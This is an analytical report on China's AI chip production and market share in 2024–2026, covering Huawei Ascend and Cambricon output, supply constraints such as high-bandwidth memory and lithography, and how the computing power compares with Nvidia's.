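Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, which is the best figure for that year. They modelled Huawei's supply of dies and memory, and forecast 805,000 chips for 2025. The market research firm IDC later counted 812,000, according to a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026).

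Only forecasts are available for 2026. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips, based on how many chips each of Huawei's memory sources could support. In April, *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026), by the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES, forecast that all Chinese vendors together would ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, up 136% from 2025. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, little more than half of IDC's count, so DIGITIMES probably leaves out many cheaper cards.

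| Year | What the source counts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Huawei Ascend chips | 507,000 | Patel and colleagues |
| 2025 | Huawei Ascend chips | 812,000 | IDC, in Khaleej Times |
| 2025 | All Chinese AI accelerator cards | 1.65 million | IDC, in Khaleej Times |
| 2026 (forecast) | Huawei Ascend chips | 1.5 million | Epoch AI |
| 2026 (forecast) | Chinese high-end accelerators | 2.12 million | DIGITIMES |

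Cambricon's accounts are firmer evidence than any of these estimates. Its revenue rose 453% to RMB 6.5 billion in 2025, Zheng Xutong reported for the business news outlet Yicai in *Chinese AI Chip Giant Cambricon Posts First Annual Profit Since Listing*. IDC counted about 116,000 Cambricon cards that year, or roughly RMB 56,000 of revenue per card. Revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was RMB 9.53 billion, up 107% from a year earlier, according to the company's third-quarter filing, *2026年第三季度报告* (2026).

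Cambricon is preparing for much higher sales. Its inventories grew 41% between June and September 2026, to RMB 11.7 billion, and it is targeting at least RMB 100 billion in revenue over 2026–2028, Zheng writes in *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍* (2026). To reach that target, it would need about RMB 10 billion a quarter from October 2026, nearly three times its third-quarter revenue.

Huawei claims, based on its own data, that it now outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, a Russian report from October 2026. At its annual conference in September, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company also admitted supply could not keep up with demand.

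### Why estimates of market share differ

Chinese suppliers accounted for 41% of the cards shipped in 2025, according to IDC, the same figure as Morgan Stanley's self-sufficiency rate for that year. If the bank's rate is a share of spending, the two figures should match only if Chinese and foreign cards had about the same average price, roughly $8,000 (the bank's $32 billion market divided by IDC's 4 million cards). But the bank lists Nvidia's H20 at about $12,000. Nvidia may have sold enough cheaper cards to bring its average down, or the bank's analysts may have taken their 41% from IDC, whose figures Reuters had reported more than five weeks before the bank's May note.

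Other firms estimate a larger market share for Chinese suppliers. In May 2025, TrendForce forecast that local chip suppliers would have 40% of the market that year and foreign ones 42%, according to SMM's *China's AI Server Market to See Rise in Local Chip Share* (2025). By June 2026, it put the foreign share for 2025 at 34%, according to Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026). The brokerage Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40% in 2025, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

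| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, probably by value | Chinese 41% | – |
| IDC, by cards shipped | Chinese 41%, Nvidia 55%, AMD 4% | – |
| TrendForce, AI servers (June 2026) | Chinese suppliers 46%, internet companies' own chips 20%, foreign 34% | 56%, 23% and 21% |
| Bernstein, basis not stated | Huawei about 40%, Nvidia about 40% | Huawei about 50%, Nvidia about 8% |

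TrendForce lists the internet companies' own chips separately. The Chinese share is 46% without them, close to Morgan Stanley's figure, and 66% with them. This can't fully explain why the estimates differ, because IDC also counts Alibaba's and Baidu's chips as Chinese and still gets 41%. Bernstein's figure for Huawei is twice IDC's, and prices explain only part of that gap. At Morgan Stanley's price of $10,000 for a 910C, 812,000 chips would be worth about $8 billion, a quarter of the bank's $32 billion figure for the market.

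China's share also depends on the market segment. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that domestic chips will take nearly 90% of the high-end market in 2026, compared with 79% of all AI servers in TrendForce's June forecast. The higher share makes sense because US controls and Beijing's restrictions affect the best foreign chips most.

This also helps reconcile IDC's 55% share for Nvidia with Jensen Huang's October 2025 statement that its share had fallen to zero. Huang was referring to advanced chips at that moment, while IDC counted a full year of shipments, including weaker cards. Sales of advanced chips barely recovered after Washington approved the H200. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new licences by November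 2026. Nvidia has since confirmed that it stopped shipping them.

### What has limited output

Different shortages have set the limit in different years:

| Year | Tightest constraint | How Huawei got around it |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Dies from Chinese factories | Dies made by TSMC |
| 2025 | High-bandwidth memory, by the end of the year | Stockpiled foreign memory |
| 2026 | High-bandwidth memory, with factory capacity also tight by November | A chip that uses slower memory |
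| 2028 (Epoch AI's forecast) | Increasingly, the performance of each chip | Larger packages and linked systems |

Morgan Stanley's analysts blamed the 2025 shortfall on SMIC's poor yield. Patel and colleagues instead blamed a memory shortage, arguing that SMIC and TSMC had together made enough dies for about 1.2 million Ascend chips but that there was too little memory to finish them all.

**Lithography.** The most advanced chip factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to print very fine circuits. Export controls keep these machines out of China, so SMIC uses an older type and prints the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. SMIC has still developed N+3, a process one step beyond the N+2 process in the bank's forecasts. According to Epoch AI, N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the 224 million of the TSMC process behind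 Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects this gap to last until at least 2030, because Chinese EUV machines probably won't be ready before then.

**Yield.** Epoch AI shows how strongly yield depends on die size, using a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those dies work and defects are equally common elsewhere, the yield of a larger die is:

**Yield = 0.70^(area ÷ 137)**

This gives a yield of 18% for the 666-square-millimetre dies in the Ascend 910C and 29% for the 480-square-millimetre dies that Morgan Stanley lists for the 950PR. The 70% is an assumption, but the results are close to the bank's yields of 20% for Chinese AI chips in 2025 and 30% for the 950PR. They also show why Huawei chose smaller dies as it came to rely more on SMIC.

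**Dies from TSMC.** According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. That was more than enough for all the Ascends they count for 2024 and 2025, which needed about 2 million dies. They think SMIC made some of the dies in those chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, suggests that SMIC may have made few or none. Either way, much of the growth in China's AI chip sales up to 2025 depended on TSMC. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's stock of TSMC dies to run out by mid-2026.

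Chinese companies also stockpiled 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month after the US announced controls in December 2024, before the controls took full effect. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has been slow to replace this supply. Patel and colleagues expected it to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000–300,000 Ascends. Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as late as 25 November 2026. Huawei sells chips with its own brand of HBM but has not said who makes it.

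Huawei's answer is the 950PR, which probably uses a slower and more plentiful type of memory. An AI model answers a request in two stages. It first processes the user's text, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes the answer word by word, which depends more on fast memory. The 950PR handles the first stage, leaving scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better at the second. Epoch AI breaks down Huawei's 2026 output by memory source:

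| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Patel and colleagues predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026. By Epoch AI's numbers, that was about right for chips with HBM, and the 950PR accounts for the difference between the prediction and Huawei's total output.

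The shortage has also raised prices. In September 2026, Huawei was quoting more than RMB 250,000 (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20–50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which cites Reuters. Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20–30%. Higher prices increase Chinese suppliers' revenue, which raises a self-sufficiency rate measured in money even if chip output stays the same.

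**Equipment and design software.** SMIC and CXMT still depend on foreign machines, but the controls have gaps. Dutch and Japanese rules have often come months after American ones, giving Chinese factories time to stock up. China can also still legally buy some older machines from the Dutch company ASML that can make 7 nm chips. Partly for these reasons, Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm or below by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027, well above Morgan Stanley's figures of 22,000 and 51,000. Design software has been a less visible limit so far. It will matter more for LogicFolding, Huawei's plan to stack layers of circuits, which Epoch AI doesn't expect in Ascend chips until 2030.

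The November 2026 US rule covers foreign packaging firms as well as foundries. Biren, Iluvatar and Enflame have responded by stressing their Chinese suppliers, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*. They will have to compete with Huawei and Cambricon for production capacity. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites a Maybank analyst who said that SMIC was already running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips.

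### How much computing power is that?

Huawei's output looks much smaller when measured by computing power than by share of Chinese sales. McGuire estimated computing power by multiplying the number of chips each company makes by their processing performance. The high case assumed 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and put Huawei's computing power at about 5% of Nvidia's that year, falling to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The median case assumed half as many chips, and the share fell to 1% by 2027. IDC later counted 812,000 chips for 2025, so the high case is the better guide for that year.

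Epoch AI reaches a similar result by expressing output in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. It estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 are equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 5.9 million to 23 million, so Huawei's total is just under 4% of Nvidia's. If Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM, its output would be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. Even if China's HBM capacity grew eighteenfold by the end of 2030, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s that year, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

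These percentages are consistent with a high self-sufficiency rate. Nvidia sells to the whole world, so Huawei could supply most of what Chinese companies buy and still make only a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia. The percentages do suggest that China would be self-sufficient with much less computing power than the United States.

The case for Huawei rests mainly on cheap inference, where memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The 950DT does better on memory speed. Epoch AI found that, at an assumed price of $20,000, it offered as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Price increases have since weakened the case, because at $37,000 the 950DT offers only about half as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300, unless the B300 has also become more expensive. However, Chinese companies can't legally buy the B300, so many of them can't choose between the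 two.

Huawei also makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Nvidia's current racks connect 72 chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix system connects 384 Ascends, and its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in late 2026, is meant to connect 8,192. Large systems suit models that divide their work among many specialised parts, because each chip holds and runs fewer of them. But data moves more slowly between distant chips in a SuperPoD, and Huawei hasn't published measurements of how much. McGuire calculates that even in the high case, Huawei could build only about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027.

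Training is harder to move to Huawei's chips. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends with help from Huawei's engineers, but couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia's chips, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's, though it could improve faster as more Chinese developers have to use it. For now, linked systems and cheaper inference make Chinese chips useful for a large share of everyday work, but there is little evidence that they close the gap in total computing power.

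### When imports fall

Restricted Nvidia chips that use more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity have ended up in China, according to *No Red Flags*, another SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). They reached this total by tracking chip production and comparing it with known data centres. They also cite public trade statistics, in which China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending there. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so the gap shows servers arriving through other countries. Some are ordinary servers, but those coming through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000–450,000 each, which suggests they are AI systems.

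Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* equates the 1.5 gigawatts to as many as 1.5 million chips. Even a million chips only as powerful as the H100 would exceed Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang insisted for years that there was no evidence of smuggling.

Chinese firms also rent chips abroad, which provide about 30% of the AI computing power available to them, an analyst at Hutong Research told Kok and colleagues. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expected this overseas capacity to grow from the equivalent of 1 million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. The extra 1.8 million would have been twice what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

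The rule has put much of that growth in doubt. Tencent has warned that its next models could take longer to develop, and Alibaba has warned that it may scale back its data centre plans. Beijing has also withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong. In this market, Chinese suppliers can sell everything they make, but they can't quickly replace the lost supply.

Under these conditions, the self-sufficiency rate can rise while Chinese companies lose computing power:

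| Invented figures, in millions of H100-equivalents | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Foreign chips bought in China | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Foreign chips rented abroad | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Total computing power | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Self-sufficiency rate, counting chips in China | 60% | 92% |

In this example, Chinese suppliers sell 22% more, but the rate rises mostly because foreign chips disappear, and total computing power falls by more than a third. The actual loss depends on which chips disappear. An H20 has less than a sixth of the processing power of an H200, so Ascends can replace lost H20s fairly easily. Replacing each smuggled or rented chip from Nvidia's latest generation would take several Ascends.
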